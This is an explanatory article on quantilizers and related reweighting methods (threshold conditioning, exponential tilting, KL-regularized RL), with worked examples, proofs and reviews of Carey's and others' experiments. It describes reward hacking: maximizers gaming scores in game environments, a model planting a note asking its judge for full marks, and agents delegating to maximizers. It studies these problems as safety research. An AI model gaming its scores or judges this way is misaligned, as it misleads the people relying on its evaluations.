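# Threshold conditioning, exponential reward tilting and quantilizers

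## Base distributions, scores and reweighting

A generative model, such as a language model, gives a probability to every output it could produce. Threshold conditioning, exponential reward tilting, KL-regularized reinforcement learning and quantilization are four ways to change those probabilities so that outputs that score high on some measure become more common and those that score low become rarer or disappear. Engineers who train language models use versions of the first three. Quantilization comes from AI safety theory. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2015 as a safer alternative to a maximizer, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score.

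Maximizers are risky because a score rarely covers everything its designers care about. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it crashes the market in the process. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the top few per cent, by score, of some distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take in its place. Its choices should then score better than typical human ones and still look broadly like them. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the idea as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build today.

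### What a score misses

Each of the four methods starts from a *base distribution* P, which assigns a probability P(x) to each output x. An output may be a text, a single action or a whole policy (a rule for acting in every situation). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats a language model this way, as a probability distribution over all the texts it could write. A *score* r(x) ranks the outputs. It may come from a human rater, a set of tests or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer.

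The *true value* of an output is how good it is by the designers' own standards, and the score only approximates it. The *hidden cost* is the score minus the true value, as defined by a commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay by the researcher Adam Jermyn. True value cannot be measured directly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses the same two functions and acknowledges that the true one is an idealization. Data on human raters support this. Korbak and colleagues report that in two early projects that trained language models on human preferences, pairs of annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time.

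Suppose a founder asks a language model for a business plan, and a judge scores every draft out of ten. Most of the drafts are plain. Some are sharp, with a better idea behind them, and a few are dazzling but rest on market figures that the model made up.

| Draft | Base probability P | Score | True value | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Sharp | 0.3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
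| Dazzling | 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 8 |

A random draft has an average score of 5.1 and an average true value of 4.3, so the judge overrates the model's work by only 0.8 points on average. But the top-scoring draft, which contains the invented figures, has a true value of 1. The usual procedure, *best-of-N*, draws N outputs from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest score, so drawing more drafts makes the founder more likely to receive the invented figures. The chance is 10% with one draft, 65% with ten and 96% with thirty.

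The numbers are made up, but real judges of business ideas are this fallible. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, had experts score about 300 AI-generated product ideas against a shared rubric. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For language technology ideas, the experts' agreement was 0.48 on market size and −0.23 on whether customers had the need at all. The experts agreed more often on which ideas belonged in the better half. An AI judge given only the rubric had near-zero agreement with the experts on many of the dimensions.

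A judge's scores can also agree well with quality on average and still fail to identify the best answer to a prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four candidate answers of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same top score, the choice among them is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. That judge's scores may still track quality well over a whole dataset if it gets the easy prompts right.

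The winner can disappoint for two reasons. The first is random error in the judge's marks, which means that the draft with the top mark has probably had some luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse, and *Decision System Engineering* (2026) identifies it in best-of-N sampling. By the formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), if noise makes up half of the variance in the candidates' scores, then on average half of the winner's lead over the typical candidate is luck. Noise of this kind makes selection less useful than it looks, but the founder still does better by selecting than by picking at random.

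The dazzling drafts are different because their high scores are wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the weakness of best-of-N to scores that match true value only on typical samples from the model. Searching for the highest score leads away from those samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a reward model therefore needs to be reliable in the regions that optimization will search, and that a good fit to the existing labels does not show that it is.

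Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect on computer programs, whose true value can be approximated by running hidden tests. A small language model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judged them without seeing the tests. For a single program, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20. For the judge's favourite out of 16, the gap was 0.588. The true pass rate rose only from 0.27 to 0.29, so almost none of the apparent gain was real. A judge almost five times the size cut the gap for the favourite out of 16 to 0.378, which is still large. Selection had little effect on the quality of the programs, whereas it makes the founder's drafts worse.

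### Density ratio and KL divergence

The obvious remedy is to push toward high scores less hard, and for that one needs a measure of how hard a method pushes. Let Q be the distribution after reweighting. The *density ratio* of an output is Q(x)/P(x), the number of times more likely it has become. Suppose a method takes the founder's model from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0, 0.5, 0.5), so that plain drafts vanish and the other two kinds are equally common. The density ratios are:

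- plain: 0 / 0.6 = 0
- sharp: 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 1.67
- dazzling: 0.5 / 0.1 = 5

The average hidden cost has risen fivefold, from 0.8 to 4. This matches the largest density ratio because only the dazzling draft has any hidden cost.

*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) boils the whole shift down to one number, the average under Q of the logarithm of the density ratio:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · ln[Q(x)/P(x)]

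An output that Q never produces adds nothing to the sum. For the three drafts, the KL divergence is 0.5 × ln 1.67 + 0.5 × ln 5 ≈ 0.26 + 0.80 = 1.06 nats. The nat is the unit when the logarithms are natural. An unchanged distribution has a KL divergence of zero. A method that always returned the dazzling draft would have a density ratio of 10 for that draft and a KL divergence of ln 10, about 2.30 nats.

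A new distribution can have a large density ratio for some output and still have a small KL divergence from the base distribution. Suppose an output's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and all other probabilities are scaled down slightly. The density ratio for that output is 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats, because it is an average over the new distribution, which still rarely produces that output. The KL divergence is the right measure to look at if the output is a harmless oddity, but designers will care about the density ratio if the output is catastrophic.

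### Four rules for reweighting

Each method fits in a line. The last column applies it to the founder's drafts, in the order plain, sharp, dazzling.

| Method | Rule | Setting | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Keep the top-scoring fraction q of the base probability, drop the rest, rescale | q = 0.2 | 0, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Threshold conditioning | Keep every output that scores at least t, drop the rest, rescale | t = 6 | 0, 0.75, 0.25 |
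| Exponential tilting | Multiply each P(x) by exp(r(x)/β), rescale | β = 2 | 0.23, 0.31, 0.46 |
| KL-regularized reinforcement learning | Train Q to maximize its average score minus β × KL(Q‖P) | β = 2 | 0.23, 0.31, 0.46, if training finds the optimum |

The quantilizer's row is the distribution from the worked example. The top fifth of the base probability consists of all of the dazzling drafts (0.1) and a third of the sharp ones (0.1). Dividing both by 0.2 gives each a probability of one half.

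Threshold conditioning is the most familiar of the four, since every filter is an example of it. Korbak and colleagues mention a chatbot that must never produce a curse word. Texts with a curse word get weight zero and all others get weight one, so the clean texts keep their relative probabilities.

Under exponential tilting, every draft keeps some probability, even the plain ones. The constant β is the temperature. A large β barely changes the base distribution, while a small β concentrates probability on the highest-scoring drafts. Nathan Lambert calls the result the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models.

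The fourth rule describes a training objective, while the other three describe a distribution directly. It has the same row as tilting because the tilted distribution maximizes that objective, though actual training only approximates this distribution. Engineers can also leave out the penalty, which removes β and the link to tilting. Lambert lists several training recipes from 2026 that do this, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. He says this is because such recipes increasingly rely on scores that a program can verify, which are much harder to exploit than a reward model's.

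### Trusted and learned bases

None of these rules uses true value, so any protection they offer has to come from P. The source of P therefore matters a great deal.

In Taylor's proposal, the base is a *trusted policy*, a source of behaviour, such as a group of human demonstrators, that does little harm on average even if some of its actions are unsafe. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, compares it to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely fine, but a search for the most extreme apple by some measure may well turn up the rotten one. The quantilizer's guarantee limits this risk: the expected harm from picking at random from the top tenth is at most ten times that of picking from the whole heap.

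The same survey asks where trusted distributions would come from, and nobody knows how to write down the probability of every action a sensible person might take. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes the natural substitute, a *learned base*, which is a model that engineers train on records of human behaviour and then prompt to describe how a good person would do the task. One risk, identified in Jermyn's essay, is that the prompt also fits a person who wrongly believes they are good.

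For the founder, the trusted policy might be a firm of consultants, and the learned base a model trained on their old drafts. Suppose the consultants never hide a note in a plan asking the judge for full marks, but the model does so once in 10,000 drafts, and the note works. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then produces such a draft one time in 100. The density ratio relative to the model is 100, which is within the limit for that q, but there is no finite ratio relative to the consultants because they never write such drafts.

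The base is nearly always learned, and often nobody has checked that it can be trusted. Korbak and colleagues use the pretrained language model as the base, with a KL penalty to keep the text fluent and varied, since training on the score alone can make a model repeat a few top-scoring outputs. A pretrained model that writes excellent English may still be a poor stand-in for a careful person.

Two questions remain about the four methods. The first is whether they are all the same kind of limited optimization. Each has a parameter (q, t or β) that keeps it short of full maximization, but a cap on every density ratio is a different limit from a penalty on the average log ratio. The second is whether the safety argument, which Taylor made for a trusted base distribution, still holds when the base is learned.

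## Quantilizers and the guarantee they carry

A quantilizer caps every density ratio at 1/q, and a short proof derives its safety guarantee from that cap. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows which outputs are harmful. But its premises are hard to meet, and the main experiments on quantilizers gave mixed results.

### The exact rule

The rule of keeping the top fraction q and rescaling does not specify how to handle outputs that tie at the cutoff score. Keeping them all would overshoot q, so Taylor's definition keeps an equal share of each.

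For an output x, let A be the total base probability of the outputs that score strictly higher than x. Let T be the total for the outputs that score the same as x, including x itself. Then:

- Q(x) = P(x)/q if A + T ≤ q, so that x lies wholly inside the top fraction
- Q(x) = 0 if A ≥ q, so that x lies wholly outside it
- Q(x) = (P(x)/q) × (q − A)/T if x straddles the cutoff

With q = 0.2, the founder's sharp drafts straddle the cutoff, with A = 0.1 and T = 0.3, so the last line gives them a probability of (0.3/0.2) × (0.1/0.3) = 0.5. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, instead orders tied outputs arbitrarily, which doesn't affect the guarantee.

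At q = 1, the quantilizer drops nothing, so Q equals P and it imitates the base. As q shrinks, the rule approaches maximization. For the founder, it reaches maximization at q = 0.1, where only dazzling drafts remain, and any smaller q gives the same result. Even then, the quantilizer maximizes only over outputs that the base could have produced.

Quantilizing a language model is easy to do by sampling. At q = 0.01, one can draw 1,000 outputs, score them all and return one of the top ten at random. The sample only estimates the cutoff, but the cap still holds exactly. Each draw has at most a one-in-ten chance of being returned, whatever its score, so no output can be more than 1,000 × 1/10 = 100 times as likely as under the base.

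### The cost bound

In every line of the definition, Q(x) is at most P(x)/q. Now take any cost c(x) that is never negative, and let k be its average under the base distribution. Its average under the quantilizer is

Σ Q(x)·c(x) ≤ Σ (P(x)/q)·c(x) = k/q

For q = 0.1, the bound gives the tenfold limit from the heap of apples, and for q = 0.01 it gives a hundredfold limit, as in MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper. The proof doesn't depend on which actions are costly, so the bound covers every non-negative cost at once, including harms that nobody has thought of.

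Suppose that one in a million actions drawn from the trusted policy causes a disaster with a million units of harm, and the rest are harmless. The trusted policy's expected harm is then 1 unit. With q = 0.1, the chance of disaster is at most one in 100,000 and the expected harm is at most 10 units. With q = 0.01, the limits are one in 10,000 and 100 units. If the disastrous action has the highest score, a maximizer takes it every time and causes a million units of harm.

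The bound also gives a floor under the true value. If the hidden cost is never negative, the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average score minus k/q. For the founder's drafts, k is 0.8:

| q | Average score | Most the hidden cost can be | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.4 | 6.75 | 2 | 4.75 |
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The best guarantee comes at q = 0.4, which removes all the plain drafts and keeps everything else. Lowering q further raises the score but raises the possible hidden error faster. The best q depends on k, the upper bound on the judge's average error. If k were above 1.1 points, a random draft would give the founder the best guarantee, and if k were below 0.3 points, q = 0.1 would.

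So someone has to estimate k. Gillen (2023), in *soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes choosing q from a generalization bound, a statistical limit on how far a learned score is likely to err on new cases. But *Embedded Agency* warns that raising the acceptable level of risk seems to improve performance until a failure that may come suddenly. The founder would see the apparent improvement in the table's second column, where the values increase from top to bottom. The true value, which the founder can't see, peaks at q = 0.4 and then collapses.

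### The best reply to an adversary

Taylor proved that no other rule that caps the density ratio at 1/q achieves a higher average score than the quantilizer. This is easiest to see by treating the problem as a game. The designer picks a distribution Q. An adversary sees Q and then assigns the outputs any hidden costs whose average under the base is at most k. The designer's payoff is the average score minus the average hidden cost.

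The adversary does the most damage by putting all the cost on the output with the highest density ratio. Suppose the founder always uses a sharp draft. The density ratio of sharp drafts is then 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and the adversary can give each one a hidden cost of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7 points, without exceeding the limit on the average. The founder's guaranteed value falls from 6 to about 3.3, which is worse than picking a draft at random. In general, if the largest density ratio is R, the adversary can inflict a loss of exactly k × R.

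A designer who wants to lose no more than k/q must therefore keep every density ratio at or below 1/q. The designer gets the highest average score under that constraint by giving the top-scoring output its maximum probability, P(x)/q, then doing the same for the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which produces a quantilizer. At the founder's best setting, q = 0.4, sharp and dazzling drafts both have a density ratio of 2.5, so the adversary has no reason to prefer one to the other. The designer should do nothing if the best guarantee is lower than the value of doing nothing.

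The game also shows why a quantilizer chooses only outputs that its base can produce. An output that the base never produces adds nothing to the average cost, so the adversary can assign it unlimited cost without raising that average. Carey shows that this defeats an obvious alternative, adding an imitation bonus to the score and then taking the single best action. In a continuous action space, each exact action has a base probability of zero, so any rule that settles on one has no guaranteed minimum performance.

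Planning for the worst case can make sense even though real judges are not adversaries. The founder's dazzling drafts have their hidden cost where an adversary would put it to harm someone who always picks the top score.

A better objection is that a founder who knew that a score of nine usually means invented figures could mark those drafts down and then maximize. The 2023 *AISC team report*, from a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, makes the general point that maximizing is always optimal for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about true value. Quantilizing is for designers who have some idea how large the judge's average error is but don't know which drafts it misjudges.

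A later essay, *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, shows that the best rule depends heavily on what exactly the designer knows about the error. If they can bound its average size under the base distribution, they should quantilize. If they can bound the root-mean-square error, which counts large errors more heavily, they should optimize harder, boosting each output's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. If they can bound the largest error anywhere, they should take the highest-scoring output that the base distribution can produce, because the adversary can't concentrate the error on a few outputs and spreading the choice therefore has little benefit.

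### Testing the premises

The guarantee is useful only if the base has a low average cost, the hidden cost is never far below zero, and the agent makes a single decision.

The base is trustworthy if its average cost is low, but this is very hard to check for rare disasters. Being 95% confident that a policy causes a disaster less than once in a million runs requires about three million runs without a disaster. One commenter on *infrafunctions and robust optimization* points out that collecting such data means running the policy many times in the real world, including its most dangerous behaviour. If the base is learned by imitating people, its average cost may also differ from theirs.

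The base need not be human. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, describes an agent that explores until it has visited every state. It then picks at random among the states whose observed reward reaches some level, goes there and stays. Strictly speaking, this is threshold conditioning, because the cutoff is a fixed reward rather than a fixed fraction. In some states, the observed reward is corrupted and higher than the true reward. In one example, a robot gets inflated readings only in the shower, and it will probably do well if many other places have a high reward. The agent's average loss comes close to zero when corrupted states are a small fraction of the total. This approach replaces trust in a human demonstrator with the assumption that errors are few, which someone still has to check.

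The premise that costs are never negative is less obvious. Ordinary actions can turn out far better or far worse than expected, and MIRI lists this among the cases where quantilizers behave poorly. Suppose that half of the actions in the base are worth 1,000 points more than their score and half are worth 1,000 less. The score is right on average, so the base looks harmless. But a 0.5-quantilizer might keep only the bad half, and then every action it takes is worth 1,000 points less than its score. The theorem still holds, because the harm alone averages 500 under the base and the quantilizer has only doubled it. But the theorem gives no reassurance here, because k has to be 500 once the benefits no longer offset the harm.

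The cap of 1/q on how much likelier an action can become applies to a single decision. When an agent quantilizes separately at each step, the caps multiply, so two steps at q = 0.1 can make a pair of actions up to 100 times as likely as under the base distribution.

### Delegating to a maximizer

The simplest form of limited optimization is satisficing, which means accepting any action whose expected score clears some minimum. An old objection is that a satisficer might build a maximizer to act for it, since this would clear almost any minimum and the satisficer's rule doesn't forbid it.

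Taylor thought that a quantilizer could avoid this, because it is unlikely to choose a high-scoring action unless that action is also reasonably common under the base. If human demonstrators would hand a decision over to a maximizer one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000. MIRI applies the same reasoning to an AI system whose task is to reduce cancer rates. Giving people some other fatal illness would lower those rates, but if that plan is very rare under the base, the quantilizer will rarely choose it.

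The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on delegation being rare in the base distribution. People do build optimizers, because optimizers work. If one plan in 200 involves building an optimizer, and those plans have the highest scores, a 0.01-quantilizer picks such a plan half the time. A commenter on *infrafunctions and robust optimization* expects that, with simple base distributions, plans that create an optimizer would normally make up most of the very top of the ranking. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to pass on its method when it improves itself or builds a successor.

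The essay on infrafunctions offers a partial answer. An agent that maximizes an ordinary score always has a reason to delete its own randomness, because a random mixture can only be optimal if every option in it is optimal too. This makes a quantilizer look unstable. But suppose the agent's goal is to do well in the worst case over a set of possible true values, which the essay calls an infrafunction. Randomizing then protects the agent from the adversary, and deleting the randomness would leave it worse off by its own standards. The essay proves that such an agent would rather keep its goal, suitably updated, than rewrite itself to pursue another. The update is awkward, though, because it depends on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose. The proof also assumes the agent already has the right bound on its errors, and the same commenter objects that getting this bound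 is most of the difficulty.

### When imitating or maximizing is better

Ryan Carey asked what happens to the guarantee when the judge can also err in the other direction. In his framework, the designer cares about the sum of an explicit reward, which is the score, and an unknown implicit reward, which is the hidden cost with its sign reversed. The designer knows from the demonstrations only that the hidden cost averages at most k. The best strategy then depends on how far the score can be wrong in each direction.

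| Possible errors in the score | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| Overrates by any amount, underrates by at most c | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's average score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Overrates by at most c, underrates by any amount | Maximizing or imitating, whichever gives more | Highest score − c, or the base's average score − k |
| Any amount in both directions | Imitating | The base's average score − k |

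Taylor's original setting is the top row with c = 0. The extra term appears because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the average. Adding c to the hidden cost makes it non-negative again, with an average of at most k + c, so the old proof applies. The extra term grows quickly. With k = 0.8, the founder's guarantee at q = 0.4 falls below a random draft's once the judge might underrate some drafts by more than 0.3 points, and no other q below 1 does better.

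In the middle row, quantilizing risks throwing away outputs with large hidden benefits. If the judge can overrate a draft by at most 2 points, the founder should take the top-scoring draft, which is then worth at least 7. If the judge can overrate by 8 points, that draft is only guaranteed to be worth 1, and a random draft is the better choice, with a guarantee of 4.3. A quantilizer with q between 0 and 1 is never the best choice in this row.

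The bottom row leaves only imitation because any departure from the base makes some output more common and another rarer. An adversary can assign a very large harm to the first and a very large benefit to the second, balanced so that the average under the base doesn't change. The infrafunction essay gets a guarantee for quantilizers despite errors in both directions, but only because it bounds the average *size* of the error, so harms and benefits can't cancel.

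Carey concludes that, in theory, quantilizing gives a useful guarantee only when an output's score can fall only so far below its true value. Such a limit seems plausible for a narrow task with a generous judge. For an agent with broad effects on the world, the bottom row seems more realistic.

### Carey's experiments

Carey also built three test environments from existing computer games and simulations, each with a score that differs from the true objective. People supplied the demonstrations.

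- **Mountain Car:** a car sits between two hills and should reach the finish line quickly. The score is how far to the right it is at each moment. Carey played the 901 demonstration runs by hand.
- **Hopper:** a simulated one-legged robot should stay up and travel forward. The score is how far it leans forward at the ankle, on average. There were 3,835 demonstrations, from Carey and a student volunteer (the two contributions that the paper lists add up to 100 fewer).
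- **Video Pinball:** the player should score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely. The score is the ordinary game score, which includes points from the trick. The 380 demonstrations came from a public dataset of people playing Atari games.

In each environment, Carey trained a reinforcement learning agent to maximize the score, an imitator to copy all the demonstrations, and several quantilizers to copy only the top-scoring ones, with q as low as 0.01. The maximizers all gamed the score. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball.

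The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three environments, but a quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, at q = 0.01. Quantilizers with a larger q did not improve much on imitation there, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilizing outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong.

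The theory does not predict this pattern. Video Pinball is the only one of the three environments where the guarantee applies, since the trick can only make the true result worse than the score, but quantilizing did no better than imitation there. Carey mentions two sources of error that the theorems leave out. The quantilizers had only a sample of demonstrations rather than the base distribution itself, and the trained networks only approximated the behaviour they copied. Sample size may explain much of the pattern, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, compared with 38 runs for Hopper. Hopper's score was also helpful, because human runs with more forward lean tended to be better. The success in Hopper shows that copying better demonstrations gives better results, which is encouraging but is little evidence that quantilizing protects against a rare and harmful error.

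Direct tests since then are hard to find. Later work on language models has mostly studied best-of-N, and some of it tries to correct the score instead of limiting the selection. For example, *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unusual for the model, aiming to keep the corrected score from ever exceeding the true value. The researchers tested this on mathematics and reasoning problems, where one can check the answers. Taylor had a very different setting in mind, where the outputs may be whole policies for acting in the world and nobody can draw a thousand of them and try each one. In Forethought's newsletter, a writer who proposed a form of risk-averse AI told a reader that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

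## Conditioning on an outcome above a threshold

If the score depends only on the output, conditioning on a score at or above a fixed threshold t gives exactly a quantilizer, so the cost bound of k/q still holds. However, a fixed threshold gives a weaker guarantee on harder tasks. The equivalence also fails when the score depends partly on chance.

### Why the two rules coincide

Let q be the base probability of scoring at least t. By the definition of conditional probability, an output x that scores at least t gets

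P(x | score ≥ t) = P(x)/q

and every other output gets zero. The quantilizer with the same q assigns identical probabilities. An output that scores at least t lies wholly inside the top fraction, because the outputs that score as high or higher have a total probability of at most q. An output that scores below t has the whole of q ranked above it, so it gets nothing.

For the founder, a mark of 6 is therefore the same as q = 0.4, the setting with the best guarantee.

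Every mark that some output can reach corresponds to a value of q, but when outputs tie, some values of q have no corresponding mark. No single mark gives the founder q = 0.2, because a mark of 6 keeps too many drafts and any higher mark keeps only the dazzling ones. The founder can match the 0.2-quantilizer by using a mark of 9 one time in three and a mark of 6 otherwise, which gives half sharp and half dazzling drafts.

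The equivalence also requires conditioning on a score of at least t. Some systems condition on a score of exactly t, which selects a slice of the base distribution rather than its top. The cap on density ratios is then one divided by the probability of that exact score, so it is usually looser. For the founder, asking for a score of exactly 6 would return only sharp drafts, which would avoid the invented figures by luck.

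### Fixing the mark or fixing the fraction

Suppose the founder keeps the mark at 6 but moves to a harder brief, on which only one draft in 1,000 scores that high. Then q falls from 0.4 to 0.001, and the cap on density ratios rises from 2.5 to 1,000. If a random draft still has an average hidden cost of 0.8 points, the bound now allows the drafts that pass to have an average hidden cost of 800 points, which guarantees nothing on a ten-point scale. The drafts that pass may also be worse, since a harder brief makes an honest 6 rarer but inventing figures no harder.

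With q fixed at 0.4, the guarantee would stay the same, but the scores would drop, and the founder could see that drop. A fixed threshold works better on easy briefs. If 90% of drafts pass, conditioning on a pass barely changes the base distribution, whereas keeping a fixed fraction still selects for higher scores that nobody needs.

The researcher Sam Marks, in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (2022), draws a similar distinction for agents built from generative models. Such an agent learns from records of people doing a task, each labelled with its *return*, the total reward over the whole attempt. The designer then asks for behaviour that goes with a high return, and Marks describes three ways to do so:

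- **Satisficer:** pick a return that would be good enough, such as 100, and keep asking for it.
- **Quantilizer:** ask for a percentile of the returns seen so far, such as the 95th, and move the target as they change.
- **Optimizer:** favour high returns in proportion to exp(return).

Marks is most enthusiastic about the quantilizer and most nervous about the optimizer, which makes an action likely if its return is high enough, however rare it is in the data. For example, if the judge gave the founder's dazzling drafts 90 points instead of 9, a quantilizer would behave the same, but exponential tilting at β = 2 would return one of them almost every time.

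Whether the satisficer is the most modest of the three methods depends on its target. If people almost never reach a return of 100, conditioning on reaching it selects more strongly than any quantilizer a cautious designer would choose.

### Drawing until something passes

The simplest implementation is rejection sampling, which draws outputs from the base and returns the first one that scores at least t. It samples exactly from the conditional distribution and takes 1/q draws on average, which is 2.5 for the founder's original brief and 1,000 for the harder one. The share of draws that pass estimates q, so the founder would notice that the harder brief had weakened the guarantee.

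The founder could also limit the number of draws. If the program stops after at most N draws, no output can be more than N times as likely as under the base, because the chance of drawing it at least once in N tries is at most N times the chance of drawing it in one. A limit of 100 therefore keeps the cap at 100 or below on every brief, though the program will sometimes return nothing.

Each halving of q doubles the average number of draws that rejection sampling needs. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that the gain in power is small for the computation required, and that training a bigger model for longer would probably use that computation better. A commenter on the essay suggests training a second model on the outputs that pass the threshold, which would move most of the computation into training.

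### Training on labels and asking for a high one

Another way to avoid repeated draws is to train a model on attempts labelled with their scores, then prompt it with a high label. If the model has learned the data perfectly, it samples from the data's distribution conditioned on that label, and each output takes one draw. But the user no longer sees how many attempts would have failed, and so doesn't see q.

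Eysenbach and Zhang (2025) explain in *Notes from an ICML 2025 Tutorial* that a model that only copies recorded behaviour can at best reproduce it, so engineers add the desired return as an input. The Decision Transformer (2021) is a well-known example. As Marks describes it, the designers turn the states, actions and rewards of an Atari game into tokens and train a transformer to predict them as a language model predicts text. Given a high score as the target, the transformer predicts the moves of a human who gets one.

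Conditioning on an outcome above a threshold requires data with scores, which ordinary web text lacks. In *Quark* (2022), Lu, Welleck and colleagues created such data by sampling continuations of prompts from GPT-2. They scored the continuations for toxicity and sorted them into five equal groups, each with its own reward token. The model then learned to write text typical of each group when given its token, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the original model. They then prompted it with the token for the least toxic group, added the new samples to the pool and repeated the process.

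The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52% to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The text stayed nearly as fluent as the original model's. Five groups correspond to q = 0.2 only relative to the current pool. The total selection relative to the original GPT-2 can become much stronger as the pool fills with the model's better outputs.

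*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence used this method to train a robot model that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. A second network, the *value function*, estimates how close the robot is to finishing the task. An action's *advantage* is how much better things went after it than the value function predicted. In training, each action comes with the text "Advantage: positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. When the robot is in use, the engineers give the model the positive label.

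The engineers set each task's threshold so that a chosen fraction of the data counts as positive. That fraction is about 30% of the human demonstrations in the initial training and about 40% of the robot's own attempts later. For T-shirts and shorts, where training on demonstrations gave a reliable but slow robot, they lowered the fraction to about 10%. These settings are roughly quantilizers with q between 0.1 and 0.4, applied to each action. The match is rough because the fraction holds over a whole task, and far fewer actions may qualify in a difficult moment.

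Further training on the robot's own attempts and on human corrections more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. In a stricter test that required folding a T-shirt with its collar facing up, two rounds of 600 attempts each raised the success rate to 97%.

Amin and colleagues also trained on the same data with PPO and with advantage-weighted regression, which gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage. Conditioning had by far the highest throughput on T-shirts and shorts. This is useful evidence on thresholds versus exponential weights, but it comes from a single task, and the methods also differ in that conditioning learns from poor actions, which weighting mostly discards.

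The robot's results measure performance and give little evidence about safety. They can't provide a useful limit on harm, because the base is a mixture of human behaviour and earlier versions of the robot, and the caps for individual actions multiply over tasks that last 5 to 15 minutes.

### When luck decides the score

A draft's text can fully determine its score, but an agent acting in the world usually controls only part of what determines its return. Suppose the base policy picks a safe action, with a return of 1, nine times in ten. Otherwise it takes a gamble that returns 2 with 20% probability and −5 with 80% probability. The gamble returns −3.6 on average, so a sensible agent would never take it.

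| Method | How often it gambles | Average return in use |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 0.54 |
| Conditioning on a return of at least 2 | 100% | −3.6 |
| Exponential tilting of whole episodes, β = 0.25 | 55% | −1.52 |
| KL-regularized reinforcement learning, β = 0.25 | about one time in a billion | 1.00 |
| Quantilizer ranking actions by average return, q ≤ 0.9 | never | 1.00 |

Only 2% of episodes under the base reach a return of 2, and all of them are winning gambles. A model that has learned from labelled episodes will therefore always gamble when conditioned on a return of 2, and it will lose four times in five. The policy would be the same if a loss subtracted five million points instead of five, because conditioning discards every episode in which the gamble lost.

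Exponential tilting has a milder version of the same problem. Safe episodes get a weight of 0.9 × e⁴, or about 49, and winning gambles get 0.02 × e⁸, or about 60. Losing gambles get almost no weight, so winning gambles make up about 55% of the total. The average return in this tilted distribution is 1.55, but an agent that copies the distribution's actions averages −1.52, because its gambles can still lose.

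The last two methods in the table average over chance outcomes before comparing actions. KL-regularized reinforcement learning gives the gamble a weight of 0.1 × e^(−14.4), since −3.6/0.25 = −14.4. The quantilizer ranks the gamble below the safe action and can select it only if q exceeds 0.9.

Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that the mistake arises because conditioning on success, or tilting toward it, changes the probabilities of everything in the episode, including events the agent can't control. Among the episodes that reach a return of 2, the gamble always wins, so an agent that takes its actions from those episodes acts as if it could control the gamble's outcome.

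In Levine's formulas, the agent should use the ordinary average of what might happen next, but tilting whole episodes replaces that average with a "soft" maximum, which the best outcomes dominate. At β = 0.25, the gamble's soft value is 0.25 × ln(0.2 × e⁸ + 0.8 × e⁻²⁰), or about 1.6. Tilting therefore ranks a gamble that loses 3.6 points on average above a guaranteed return of 1.

This is dangerous when the target is slightly higher than the return safe behaviour can achieve. If the target is a return of at least 1, conditioning keeps all the safe episodes and the few winning gambles, so the agent gambles only about 2% of the time.

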